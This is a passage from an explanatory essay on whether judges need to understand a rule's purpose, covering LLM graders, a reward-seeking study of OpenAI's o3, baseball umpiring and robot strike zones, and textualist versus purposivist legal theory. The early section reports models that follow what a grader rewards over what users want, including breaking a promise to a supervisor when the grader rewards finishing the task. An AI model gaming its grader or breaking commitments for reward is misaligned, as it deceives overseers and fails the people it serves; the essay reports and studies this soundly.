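In a separate analysis of cases that most judging methods got wrong, Qwen often accepted attempts that ignored a condition stated in the instruction, such as "nearest" in a request to find the nearest parking lot. These attempts violated the instruction's wording as well as its purpose, so a judge that checked every condition would have caught them without knowing why anyone needed to park nearby.

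### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model might learn not just to fool one judge but, more generally, to work out what the grader wants and do that, even when it knows that users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

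A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way when the grader rewards what people want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made pairs of copies of each version and trained them on fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then measured:

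grader gap = how often a copy uses the style when the grader prefers it − how often a copy uses it when users prefer it

If a model uses double quotation marks 70% of the time when the grader prefers them and 20% of the time when users prefer them, the gap is 50 percentage points. Contrasting the two preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

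The average grader gap across 14 coding tests grew during o3's training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose whether to break that promise to finish a coding task. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

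| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. It could be very honest, but mostly when it believed honesty would earn a reward. The study covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

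*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives a simpler example. A late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

These experiments changed what the models believed about the grader but didn't vary how well any real grader understood its task, so they can't show whether judges that don't understand the purpose of their task make models more reward-seeking. They do suggest that a model can know what people want and still follow the grader, like the clerk who chose summary A because the supervisor checked only word counts.

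A better rubric would only partly solve this problem for the tenant. If the developer added a line about the penalty for leaving early, a reward-seeking model would start mentioning the penalty. But if the next lease renewed automatically unless the tenant objected, and the rubric didn't cover renewals, the model might leave that out even though it could infer that the tenant would want to know.

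## Do referees need to know what the game is for?

Sports rulebooks have the same problem as the lease rubric. Nobody can write one that covers everything that might happen in a game, and players have good reason to exploit the gaps. Philosophers of sport have argued for decades about what a referee should do when the rules give no answer or an absurd one. Many of their examples involve baseball umpires.

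*What Do Umpires Do Exactly?* (Piacente, 2017) starts from the usual view that an umpire sees what happened, applies the relevant rule impartially and announces the result. This is formalism, the view that a referee should apply the rules as written. Joe Brinkman, a major-league umpire, summed it up in an umpires' handbook: "rules are all an umpire has to work with."

There is a good case for formalism. Both teams can read the rules before the game, and an umpire often has only a second or two to make a call. If umpires could set aside any rule that seemed bad for the game, teams would have a reason to dispute every close call, and they couldn't know in advance which rules would apply.

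### Three awkward calls

In 1983, George Brett of the Kansas City Royals hit a home run against the New York Yankees that would have put his team ahead in the last inning. But Brett had spread pine tar, a sticky substance that improves the grip, too far up the bat. When the Yankees' manager objected, Brinkman's crew of umpires measured the pine tar and reluctantly called Brett out, which ended the game.

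Lee MacPhail, the president of the American League, overturned the decision. He thought teams should win or lose "on the playing field", not on technicalities. The extra pine tar hadn't helped Brett hit the ball, and the limit existed mainly to keep baseballs clean. Brett's bat, like summary B with its ten extra words, broke a rule but did little harm to what the rule protected.

The umpire Wes Curry had the opposite problem in 1887, when no rule covered the play before him. A Louisville player named Mack scored, then blocked Brooklyn's catcher from tagging the next Louisville runner. The rules forbade runners to interfere with fielders, but Mack had stopped being a runner when he scored. Curry called the second runner out anyway. According to Pitcher List's *can we ignore the written rules of baseball*, this ruling later became rule 7.09(e).

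The modern rulebook leaves room for calls like Curry's. Blake (2012), in *Umpires as Legal Realists*, points out that the rulebook gives umpires authority over anything the rules don't cover. After an earthquake interrupted the 1989 World Series, the umpires used this authority to announce that play would continue through any further tremor, as it would after a bad bounce. A formalist can accept that decision because a rule authorized it. But the rule didn't help the umpires choose between stopping play and letting it continue.

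The third example involves thousands of calls. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to the middle of the chest. Otherwise the pitch is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

Umpires have long used a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook. Blake reports that they almost never called a strike above the belt. Baseball America's *If Robot Umpires Stick Around, Will A New Strike Zone Follow?* describes the umpires' zone as an oval that grows when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and shrinks when the batter has two strikes and no balls. These changes help whichever player is behind, so they may keep the contest closer.

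Piacente notes that baseball redefined the strike zone twelve times after 1876, yet batting averages mostly stayed around .260. He takes this as a sign that umpires were following some unwritten rule. The evidence is weak because players adapt and baseball changed other rules too. After pitchers dominated the 1968 season, for example, the leagues lowered the mound they throw from. An umpire who shrinks the zone with two strikes may just be reluctant to put a batter out on a close call, without thinking about the good of the game.

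### Russell's reply and Dworkin's chess referee

The philosopher J.S. Russell used all three examples against Brinkman's maxim. In *Taking Umpiring Seriously* (2004), he argued that umpires should interpret rules by principles of fair play and sportsmanship, so that "the good conduct of games is maintained". In an earlier paper, *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?* (1999), he argued that umpires should also protect the skills a game exists to test.

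On this view, Curry was right because players who had already scored could otherwise wrestle with the catcher on every play. MacPhail was right because the umpires' decision cancelled a feat of hitting for a reason unrelated to hitting. Russell still wants umpires to apply the rules as written in ordinary cases, which are the vast majority.

Russell borrowed this approach from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who had used baseball as an example of rules that apply in an all-or-nothing way. Graber's *Law and Sports Officiating* quotes Dworkin as writing that an official cannot accept the three-strikes rule and then decide that a batter with three strikes is not out. But that rule is only as clear as the definition of a strike.

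In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin considers a vaguer rule, under which a player in a chess tournament must forfeit the game for "unreasonably" annoying an opponent. One player keeps smiling at the other, as the grandmaster Mikhail Tal once smiled at Bobby Fischer, and the other becomes too unnerved to concentrate. The referee has to decide whether the smiling is unreasonable.

To decide whether a player's smile warrants a forfeit, Dworkin's referee has to ask what kind of game chess is, because neither a dictionary nor the rules for moving the pieces will settle the question. Everyone agrees that chess tests the intellect. If it does so in the way poker does, unnerving an opponent is part of the skill. If it is more like mathematics, the smile interferes with what the game is testing, and the referee has a reason to declare a forfeit.

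Dworkin does not let the referee decide by personal conviction. A referee who believes that clever people already get too much out of life would still be wrong to allow the smile on the grounds that it gives the less clever player a better chance. Chess is a contest of intellect, and the referee needs to understand that purpose but doesn't have to approve of it.

### Principles need interpreting too

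Piacente objects that Russell has only moved the problem. If umpires need a principle to interpret a rule, they will need a second principle to interpret the first, and so on without end.

His example is the home-run hitters of the 1990s and 2000s who used performance-enhancing drugs. Their records shouldn't count if sportsmanship means fair competition, but perhaps they should if it means athletic excellence. Russell's principle doesn't settle which meaning to use. Piacente concludes that umpires should instead decide each case as earlier umpires decided similar ones, as common-law judges do.

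Russell could reply that precedent has the same gap. Curry could have compared Mack to a runner who blocks a catcher, or to a player who has finished running and has no further part in the play. Past calls don't show which comparison is better. The first seems better because blocking the catcher spoils the contest in both cases, and that reason depends on what the game is for.

Piacente could also deny that the regress ever starts. He appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that rules depend on a shared way of life. Wittgenstein also argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, because otherwise no rule could guide anyone. People who know baseball don't need to consult a theory of sportsmanship to see that a player shouldn't grab the catcher.

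Besides, a principle can settle one case and leave another open. Fair competition and athletic excellence may conflict over drug use, but both favour Brett, who gained no unfair advantage and hit the ball very well.

None of these replies removes the formalist's worry about predictability, because two umpires who know the game equally well could still disagree about drugs. *Calling The Game In Accordance With Its Tenor* agrees with Russell that officials don't always have to apply a rule, but it rejects his reliance on Dworkin. It draws instead on inclusive legal positivism, the theory that social practice determines what counts as law and can make values part of it. On this view, officials should follow the "tenor of the game", so they still need to know what that tenor is.

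Philosophers are still arguing about Russell's theory. *The Sport Philosophy of J.S. Russell* (2025), a special journal issue, includes articles by Sinclair MacRae on the good conduct of sports, Mitchell Berman on the concept of a rule in baseball, and Aaron Harper on what his title calls "the vice of formalism". Russell's response to the contributors is 53 pages long.

### When to let a violation go

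Berman, a legal scholar, had earlier asked whether referees should be more lenient at decisive moments. The main example in *Let 'Em Play* (2011) is the 2009 US Open tennis semi-final, where an official called a foot fault on Serena Williams because her foot touched the baseline as she served. She lost the point, which left her one point from defeat.

Berman defends some leniency because a penalty can hurt a player far more than the violation helped. Suppose a server wins 60% of points when serving legally and 61% with a foot slightly over the line, and the penalty is losing the point. Winning a point instead of losing it might raise the server's chance of winning the match by 2 percentage points early in the match and by 30 near the end.

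| | Gain from the foot fault | Cost of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Early point | 0.02 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
| Late point | 0.3 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

In both cases the penalty is 60 times as large as the gain from the violation, but the difference between them grows from about 1 percentage point to almost 18. If a match should reward the better player, an official has more reason to overlook a trivial foot fault late in the match. But players may then start stepping over the line on the points that matter most. Berman's *On Interpretivism and Formalism in Sports Officiating* (2011) discusses the wider dispute between Russell's approach and formalism.

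Leniency can also become a custom that players rely on, and enforcing the written rule can then surprise them. Blake describes baseball's "neighborhood play", in which a fielder catches the ball near second base and throws to first without touching second. The rules require the fielder to touch the base, but umpires traditionally called the runner out anyway, because a fielder standing on the base might be hurt by the sliding runner. In a 2009 playoff game, the umpire Jerry Layne applied the written rule instead, and the fielding team's manager ran out to protest.

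### A judge that knows only a rectangle

Baseball now has a judge with no idea of any of this. Since the start of the 2026 season, batters, pitchers and catchers in Major League Baseball (MLB) have been able to challenge an umpire's call of ball or strike. The Automated Ball-Strike System, or ABS, then decides. It isn't a language model, and it doesn't read the rulebook. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), MLB's guide, explains the geometry:

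1. Before the season, independent testers measure each player's height.
2. During the game, cameras track the ball to find where it crosses an upright plane through the middle of home plate, 8.5 inches from the front and back.
3. The system draws a rectangle on that plane. It is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.
4. If any part of the ball touches the rectangle, the pitch is a strike.

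For a batter who is 70 inches tall, the rectangle starts 18.9 inches above the ground and ends at 37.45 inches. The ball's radius is about 1.45 inches, so the test is:

strike if distance from the ball's centre to the rectangle ≤ 1.45 inches

The score, the inning and the players' reputations make no difference. The outfielder Harrison Bader, who played with an earlier version in the minor leagues, liked it for the formalist's reason. Blum reports in *What is a strike in baseball?* that Bader valued always knowing what the zone was, even if it was "a little funkier".

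Some earlier versions were very odd. One measured pitches at the front of the plate, where a slow curveball could clip the bottom of the zone and then land in the dirt. MLB's guide says nobody who watches baseball would agree that this was a strike. Mike Tauchman, another outfielder, told Blum about striking out on two pitches at his ankle.

| Earlier version | What went wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|
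| Zone at the front of the plate | Curveballs that landed in the dirt counted as strikes | MLB moved the zone to the middle of the plate |
| Three-dimensional zone | Curving pitches could nick an edge and count as strikes | MLB made the zone flat |
| Zone 19 inches wide | A pitcher got strikes that umpires hadn't given him even in college | MLB narrowed the zone to 17 inches |

MLB also lowered the top of the zone from 56% of the batter's height to 51% in 2023, before settling on 53.5%.

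In all these versions, the system could measure a pitch accurately and still produce a call that players found absurd. The fault was in the rule, so more precise cameras would not have fixed it. The system's output did not mark the ankle-high strikes as mistakes. Players and officials noticed them because they already had an idea of what a strike should be. A commenter on a FanGraphs article said the zone's purpose is to force pitchers to throw pitches that batters can hit.

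The revised zone still differs from the rulebook's, which is three-dimensional. Andrews, in FanGraphs' *Q: Are We Not Men? A: We Are Robo!* (2025), illustrates the difference with a curveball from Max Scherzer that ABS placed about 4 inches below the zone. If the ball was falling at an angle of 9.9 degrees, it was higher when it crossed the front of the plate:

8.5 inches × tan 9.9° ≈ 1.48 inches

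Scherzer's pitch was therefore still about 2.5 inches too low. But a similar curveball only an inch too low at the middle of the plate would have clipped the front of the rulebook's zone. An umpire could correctly call it a strike under the rulebook and still have the call correctly overturned under ABS's own rule. Andrews cites an estimate that about 1% of the pitches batters let pass in 2024 were strikes under the rulebook but balls under ABS's rule.

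### What happened in 2026

Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, and 5,686 of them, or 54%, overturned the umpire's call, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Associated Press, 2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Games averaged 4.35 challenges, so ABS changed about 2.3 calls per game.

Players challenge only a few calls, usually ones they think they can overturn, so the overturn rate for challenged calls overstates how often umpires are wrong. On Science Friday's *A Rookie Robot Umpire Takes The Field* (2025), Andrews said that, according to MLB, umpires' accuracy was 93% overall and 82% for pitches within one ball's width of the edge of the zone.

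The success rate also depends on what is at stake. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), by mid-June players had won 59% of challenges to the first pitch of a batter's turn, but only 38% when the batter had three balls and two strikes, so that the next call would end the turn. Players were presumably more willing to risk a doubtful challenge when the call mattered more.

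The effect on play is harder to judge. FanSided's *Dylan Cease and Jacob Misiorowski are exposing the biggest ABS myth* (2026) reported that the strike zone shrank by about 11% early in the season and that walks rose sharply. Two or three overturned calls a game could hardly shrink the zone that much, so umpires may have started calling pitches more like ABS would. But the strikeout rate was almost the same as in 2025.

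MLB could have let the machine make every call, and it tested this in Triple-A, the highest minor league. In 2023, 12.7% of batters there walked under full automation, compared with 10.2% under human umpires the year before. According to MLB's guide, the extra walks made games drag, and full automation would also have ended pitch framing, the catcher's skill of receiving a ball so that it looks like a strike. In a survey of Triple-A players and coaches, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% human umpires alone and 16% full automation. But 69% of fans surveyed at the 2025 preseason games wanted full automation eventually.

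Whether to keep framing depends on what baseball should reward. If the aim is to find out where the ball went, framing misleads the umpire, but if catching well is one of the skills the game tests, full automation would remove part of the contest. ABS can measure a pitch to a fraction of an inch, but that doesn't help anyone choose between these views.

### Who supplies the purpose

ABS doesn't need to know what baseball is for because people who do know wrote its rule and revised it after watching the results. They had unusually good conditions for this. The system applies the same test to every pitch, cameras can measure everything the test depends on, and players complain at once if it calls a strike at the ankle. The developers also had about seven years of trials, starting in the independent Atlantic League in 2019.

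A judge of lease summaries would have few of these advantages. Leases vary more than pitches do, and a tenant might not discover for months that a summary left out a penalty. By then the judge could have approved thousands of summaries with the same fault.

Even in baseball, people have had to stop players from exploiting the rule. A shorter batter has a smaller strike zone, and when Triple-A began using measured heights, hundreds of players "magically got much shorter", as Andrews put it on Science Friday. MLB now has a research institute check the measurements with biomechanical analysis. But measuring height in advance did close an older loophole, because a batter can no longer shrink the zone by crouching.

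Umpires also still handle the parts of a challenge that don't depend on the pitch's location. They reject a challenge if they think someone in the dugout helped the player decide. If ABS changes a call after other players have reacted to it, the umpires work out what to undo. Suppose a runner steals third base on a pitch that the umpire calls a fourth ball, and ABS then changes the call to a third strike. The batter is out, but the runner may stay at third if the original call didn't affect the catcher's throw.

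MLB is testing whether ABS could also judge checked swings, in which a batter starts to swing and then stops. The rulebook doesn't define how far a bat has to travel to count as a swing. Umpires and players have relied on a convention that the bat must pass the front of home plate, but a camera system needs an exact limit. So for a 2026 trial in Triple-A's Pacific Coast League, MLB counted a swing when the angle between the bat's head and its handle exceeded 45 degrees, according to I-100's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?*

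Batters won 55.5% of their appeals. The share of swings that missed fell from 25.3% to 24.1%, but barely changed in another Triple-A league where umpires used the same limit without ABS appeals. That drop could be welcome in a sport where the number of strikeouts is a concern. But Brandon Gomes, the general manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, thinks the angle may need a slight change because some swings ruled as checked could look like full ones. MLB's commissioner has said the major leagues won't use the system for checked swings before 2028, which leaves at least one more season to debate the angle.

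## Why do some lawyers want judges to ignore purpose?

Some lawyers, called textualists, think a judge should apply a law according to the ordinary meaning of its words, while purposivists think a judge should read those words in light of the law's purpose. Textualists can accept that every law has a purpose and still doubt that judges should have the power to decide what that purpose is.

### The truck in the park

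The most famous example is from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

A judge can't decide a case in the penumbra by logic alone. A judge might reason that the rule bans vehicles, that roller skates are vehicles, and that the rule therefore bans roller skates, but nothing in the rule establishes the middle step. The judge has to choose, and Hart thinks a sound choice depends on some idea of what the law ought to be. So he doesn't want judges to ignore purpose altogether. He also argues, according to course notes from Pomona College, that a law with some unclear applications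 can still be clear in most cases.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters in the core too. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Residents who think it would be an eyesore object that the rule bans vehicles. Because the truck works, it seems to belong to the core, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was disputing the idea that language alone fixes the core, and probably had little objection to the penumbra.

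Fuller argues that a car is an easy case because it would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have. The town would want to exclude a noisy car whether it wanted quiet or wanted to protect pedestrians, so the judge can reach that answer without consciously thinking about purpose.

Fuller's other example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. At 3 a.m., the police arrest a passenger who has nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. Only the passenger has slept, but the man with the blanket is much closer to what the law was meant to stop. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

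Releasing the passenger is easier to defend than fining the other man, who could have read the law and believed that staying awake was enough to obey it. Schauer (1991) notices a similar difference in a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems to require less authority than extending the rule to cover bears and pigs.

### Purposes behind purposes

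Henry Hart (not the Oxford philosopher) and Albert Sacks gave purposivism its standard method in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials from 1958. A judge following this method first asks what purpose to attribute to the law, assuming that reasonable legislators wrote it for reasonable ends. The judge then picks the interpretation that best serves that purpose, as long as the law's wording allows it. If the park rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, a truck on a pedestal doesn't threaten that purpose. "Vehicle" can mean something that people drive around, so the judge can allow the memorial.

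Thirty years later, Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, wrote that putting purpose above text was close to the standard approach to American statutes. He objected that a purpose usually has a further purpose behind it. Suppose the park rule is for peace and quiet, which the town values because it makes residents happy. A local athlete comes home with Olympic gold medals, joined by a popular president who can't walk, and the park is the only suitable place for their motorcade. Banning the motorcade would keep the park quiet but disappoint the residents. If a judge may set aside the rule's words to serve its purpose, the same logic lets the judge set aside that purpose to serve the deeper one.

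A purposivist could reply that judges should stop at the first purpose. Schauer accepts that they could, but the first purpose would then work like a rule, and would sometimes give bad results for the same reason that rules do.

Schauer also rejects Fuller's claim about language. If shells washed up on a beach in the shape of the letters C-A-T, an English speaker would think of a small pet, although nobody had meant anything by them. Similarly, people can understand "no vehicles in the park" without knowing why the town adopted it. They may think it silly to ban the memorial, but only because they already see that the words cover it. This reply works less well if the memorial, a truck that nobody drives, isn't really a vehicle. Schauer admits the example may be flawed and stipulates that the truck is a vehicle.

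### The case for following the words

Schauer's defence of formalism begins with the fact that rules are generalizations, so they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it. A judge who dropped such a rule whenever it failed to serve its purpose would be treating it as a rule of thumb, whereas a real rule gives the judge a reason to follow it even when the result is bad.

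Schauer acknowledges that a judge who must ignore some of the facts can do worse than the ideal decision but never better. However, the restriction makes verdicts more predictable and places tighter limits on the judge's power.

To exempt the memorial, a judge needs the power to decide what the ban is for. If nobody wrote the purpose down, one judge could legitimately decide it is for quiet, another for clean air, and another for preventing accidents. An electric car might then be allowed under the first two purposes but not the third, so its owner could no longer rely on the word "vehicle". Some judges will also misread a purpose that is clear.

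Whether the limits are worth having depends on who the judges are. The limits get in the way of wise judges, but they also restrain those who are "misguided, incompetent, wicked, power-hungry, or simply mistaken". It is hard to predict which kind a court will get. Even the person who would make the best decision may not be the right person to make it. Schauer thinks people could reasonably want the public to make a country's moral decisions even if the University of Michigan's philosophy department would make better ones.

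Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice and leading textualist, gave further reasons in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). The paper is mainly about rules that judges announce in their decisions, but much of it also applies to statutes. Scalia observes that children will accept a ban on television but not a ban that applies to only one of them. Litigants likewise want to see that courts treat them the same way as others, and a judge can show this more easily by pointing to a clear rule than by weighing nine factors in one case and ten in the next. A judge who announces a rule must also follow it in later cases, even if the judge dislikes the result. And a firm rule makes it easier for a judge to protect an unpopular defendant.

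But judges who apply a rule literally can overlook differences that matter. Under the railway law, they would have to treat an exhausted passenger like someone who sleeps in the station every night. Scalia accepts that every rule fits some cases badly, but argues that a perfect answer is only one of several things worth having.

Schauer also considers a compromise he calls presumptive formalism, in which the judge follows the words unless the result would be absurd. The memorial truck would be allowed into the park. A quiet electric golf cart that can't exceed ten miles an hour would still be kept out, although it does little harm. The compromise gives up some predictability and still produces some bad results. It could also fail if judges began to call every result they disliked absurd.

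### Counting the mistakes

A simple calculation shows when following the words produces fewer mistakes. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases, and text and purpose support different verdicts in 50 of them. If a verdict counts as a mistake when it defeats the law's purpose, a judge who follows only the text and always reads it correctly makes 50 mistakes.

A purpose-aware judge gets 40 of those 50 cases right and 10 wrong. But this judge also looks for a purpose in the other 950 cases, and in a share p of them misreads it and reaches the wrong verdict. The two judges make the same number of mistakes when:

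10 + 950p = 50

p = 40 / 950 ≈ 4.2%

| Share of ordinary cases misread (p) | Text-only judge's mistakes | Purpose-aware judge's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 19.5 |
| 4.2% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 105 |

A judge who considers purpose can be right about it in 95% of ordinary cases and still do worse overall than one who never considers it. There are so many ordinary cases that a small error rate in them outweighs a large improvement in the hard ones.

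Even at 4.2%, a formalist would prefer the text-only judge. If each case has two possible verdicts, the purpose-aware judge rules against the wording in 80 cases, 40 correctly and 40 by mistake. People who had planned around the wording would lose in all 80.

The value of p will be low if the law's purpose is obvious or the legislature wrote it down. It will be higher if the law was a compromise between groups with different aims, or if lawyers are good at inventing plausible purposes that suit their clients. It also depends on how readily the judge departs from the words. Suppose a presumptive formalist corrects only 25 of the 50 hard cases but misreads just 0.5% of the others. That judge makes about 30 mistakes, fewer than the text-only judge makes.

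The mix of cases matters as well. Schauer notes that clear cases seldom reach a court, because few people will pay to fight a hopeless one. If the parties settle 900 of the 950 ordinary cases, the judge sees only 100 cases, half of them hard. A purpose-aware judge would then have to misread 80% of the remaining ordinary cases to do as badly as a text-only judge:

10 + 50p = 50

But people settle those 900 cases partly because they know how a court would decide them. If judges weighed purpose freely, their decisions would be harder to predict, so more people would go to court and the number of ordinary cases there would rise again.

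The calculation also assumes that serving the purpose is always the right result. A textualist might say that fining the man with the blanket would be a mistake however well it served the railway's purpose, because he broke no law.

### Does a verdict need a reason behind it?

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if its opinions were indistinguishable from a good human judge's. He imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict every word a human judge would write by analysing patterns in other texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true explanation is that certain arrangements of words tend to accompany certain others. This explains how the monster produced the order but gives Tom no reason to pay.

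The monster's written opinion contains legal reasons because a human's opinion would have contained them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that these reasons played no part in the decision. He believes the same of any AI system that works by finding correlations, even if it is conscious and understands every word it writes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is compatible with formalism. A human judge who applied a foolish rule mechanically would meet his standard, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of reason. He thinks a machine can't act even on that reason and can only predict what someone who followed the rule would decide.

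He finds juries the hardest objection to answer. They decide serious cases without explaining themselves, and different jurors may have different reasons for the same verdict. He suggests that each juror still votes for a reason, but he isn't sure this answers the objection.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's premise that AI systems only predict what people would say or approve of is also questionable. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 can't have been a prediction of a human proof, because nobody had one. He could respond that the system still found the proof through correlations. But human reasoning depends on brain cells that don't understand law, and he doesn't think this prevents people from deciding for reasons. He says that human reasoning, unlike an algorithm, can't be reduced to the physical processes beneath it. Much of his case against machines depends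 on that contrast, which he supports mainly by appealing to a consensus.

Changing the facts of a case could help show whether an AI judge's stated reason produced its verdict. Suppose the judge allows the memorial on the ground that the truck will never move. If the town then plans to drive the truck around the park every Sunday, the verdict should change. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably didn't produce the verdict. Passing many such tests wouldn't prove that the judge acts on reasons in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's sense, but Tom would at least know that the explanation he received was connected to the outcome.

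The argument is most persuasive when the law allows more than one verdict. A losing party may then accept the result partly because someone weighed the reasons for it. A well-written opinion added afterwards can't substitute for that weighing.

### Should persuasion be the test?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft, Volokh argues that people should assess an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. He proposes a contest between a program and, say, ten average human judges. A panel of experienced evaluators, such as retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Volokh would consider the program good enough to use if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average contestant's.

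The program could choose its verdicts in the same way. For each possible result, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can. It then estimates how persuasive each opinion is and chooses the result with the highest score. If its best opinion for allowing the memorial scores 8 out of 10 and its best for banning it scores 6, it allows the memorial.

Volokh uses persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, and may think more than one is defensible. For disputes about facts, he would use cases where the truth is known from evidence the contestants don't see. He anticipates the worry about manipulation and replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders.

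The panel may still not be ready for a machine that chooses its arguments by how persuasive they are. The training experiments showed that a model rewarded for winning a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An opinion can also persuade by omission. If it never mentions an inconvenient clause in a lease, a panel that hasn't seen the lease might find it very convincing. A fairer test would show the panel the full record and the best opinion on each side, and would repeat the contest with new evaluators after every change to the program.

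Persuasion also doesn't settle the dispute between text and purpose. Evaluators who agreed with Scalia would choose a textualist machine, and those who agreed with Fuller would choose a purposivist one. Volokh might count this as an advantage, because his test can measure whatever qualities people want in a judge. But whoever appoints the panel must then choose between the two approaches.

### A perfectly predictable judge

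Some textualists already see a use for language models. In a 2024 insurance case, the American federal judge Kevin Newsom suggested the models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber goes much further and imagines a new republic in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI decides every case. Citizens can also describe something they plan to do and ask Judge.AI whether it is legal. If they go ahead, Judge.AI must stick to its answer.

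Kieffaber argues that a consistent textualist must welcome this system. Textualists also defend their approach on grounds of democracy and legitimacy, but he thinks the value of both lies in predictability. In his view, democracy guarantees neither freedom nor goodness, because a majority can vote for almost anything, including the end of its own freedom. He thinks a state differs from a warlord because people can predict when the state will use force. If textualists want only predictability, a machine that offers it perfectly is the best judge they could have.

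Schauer offers textualists a reply to Kieffaber. He thinks the arguments for rules from certainty and predictability are overstated, and he defends rules mainly as a way to allocate power. A textualist who agrees can want judges to follow the words because elected legislators chose them, and still ask who trains Judge.AI and who may change it. Kieffaber could answer that this is an appeal to democracy, which he has already addressed. But people can care who makes a decision without believing the decision will be good.

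Kieffaber stipulates that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy, but in Hart's penumbra the words have no accurate answer. The word "vehicle" does not settle whether roller skates count, so Judge.AI would have to choose. Citizens could predict its choice because they could ask in advance, not because the choice came from the text. A machine that tossed a coin once for each question and kept to the result would be equally predictable, and so would a purposivist machine that gave binding answers. Kieffaber's invention therefore weakens one of the main reasons for preferring text. If people can find out beforehand how a judge will read a law's purpose, they no longer need to rely on the words alone.

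### Formalism for machines

The argument about power is stronger when the judge is a machine. A human judge who misreads the purpose of the park rule does so in one courtroom, and other judges may read it differently. If a country used copies of one AI judge, they would probably all make the same mistake. A 4% error rate might then mean the system got every case of a certain kind wrong. Whoever controlled the model could also change how every copy interprets a law's purpose with a single update.

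A cheap AI judge might also hear many of the ordinary cases that people now settle. Schauer imagines a legal system with roving officials who, like umpires, rule on everything as it happens. Such a system would be impractical with human judges but perhaps not with AI. Most of its cases would be ordinary, so purpose-aware judging would stop being worthwhile at a lower rate of misreading. That threshold would fall from 80% back towards 4.2%.

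However, a text-only machine would be easier to exploit. A company could ask Judge.AI about thousands of versions of a plan until it found one that satisfied the law's wording and defeated its purpose. Suppose this raised the number of hard cases from 50 to 150 in every 1,000, and a purpose-aware judge still got a fifth of them wrong. The judges would then be equal when:

30 + 850p = 150

p ≈ 14%

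A purpose-aware machine could misread far more ordinary cases and still do better overall than a formalist one. Formalism would have limited the judge's power partly by shifting power to the people best at finding loopholes.

Developers can also test a machine more thoroughly than a government can test a candidate for judge. They could give it thousands of cases in which the lawmakers had explained their purpose, and estimate p before it decided any real cases. Schauer's argument for restraining all judges depends partly on the difficulty of telling good judges from bad ones. A reliable estimate of p would weaken that argument, although it wouldn't answer the objection that the public never gave the machine this power.

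Presumptive formalism would suit an AI judge better than either extreme. It would keep the machine close to the legislators' words, and a person could decide the few cases where the result looked absurd. But the machine would need some idea of the park rule's purpose to recognize that banning the memorial is absurd and banning the golf cart is not.

An AI judge would also have to follow the words when it disagreed with the result. Schauer treats whether human judges do this as an empirical question, and concludes from the limited research available in 1988 that they sometimes do.

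## Do language models apply the letter of a rule or its purpose?

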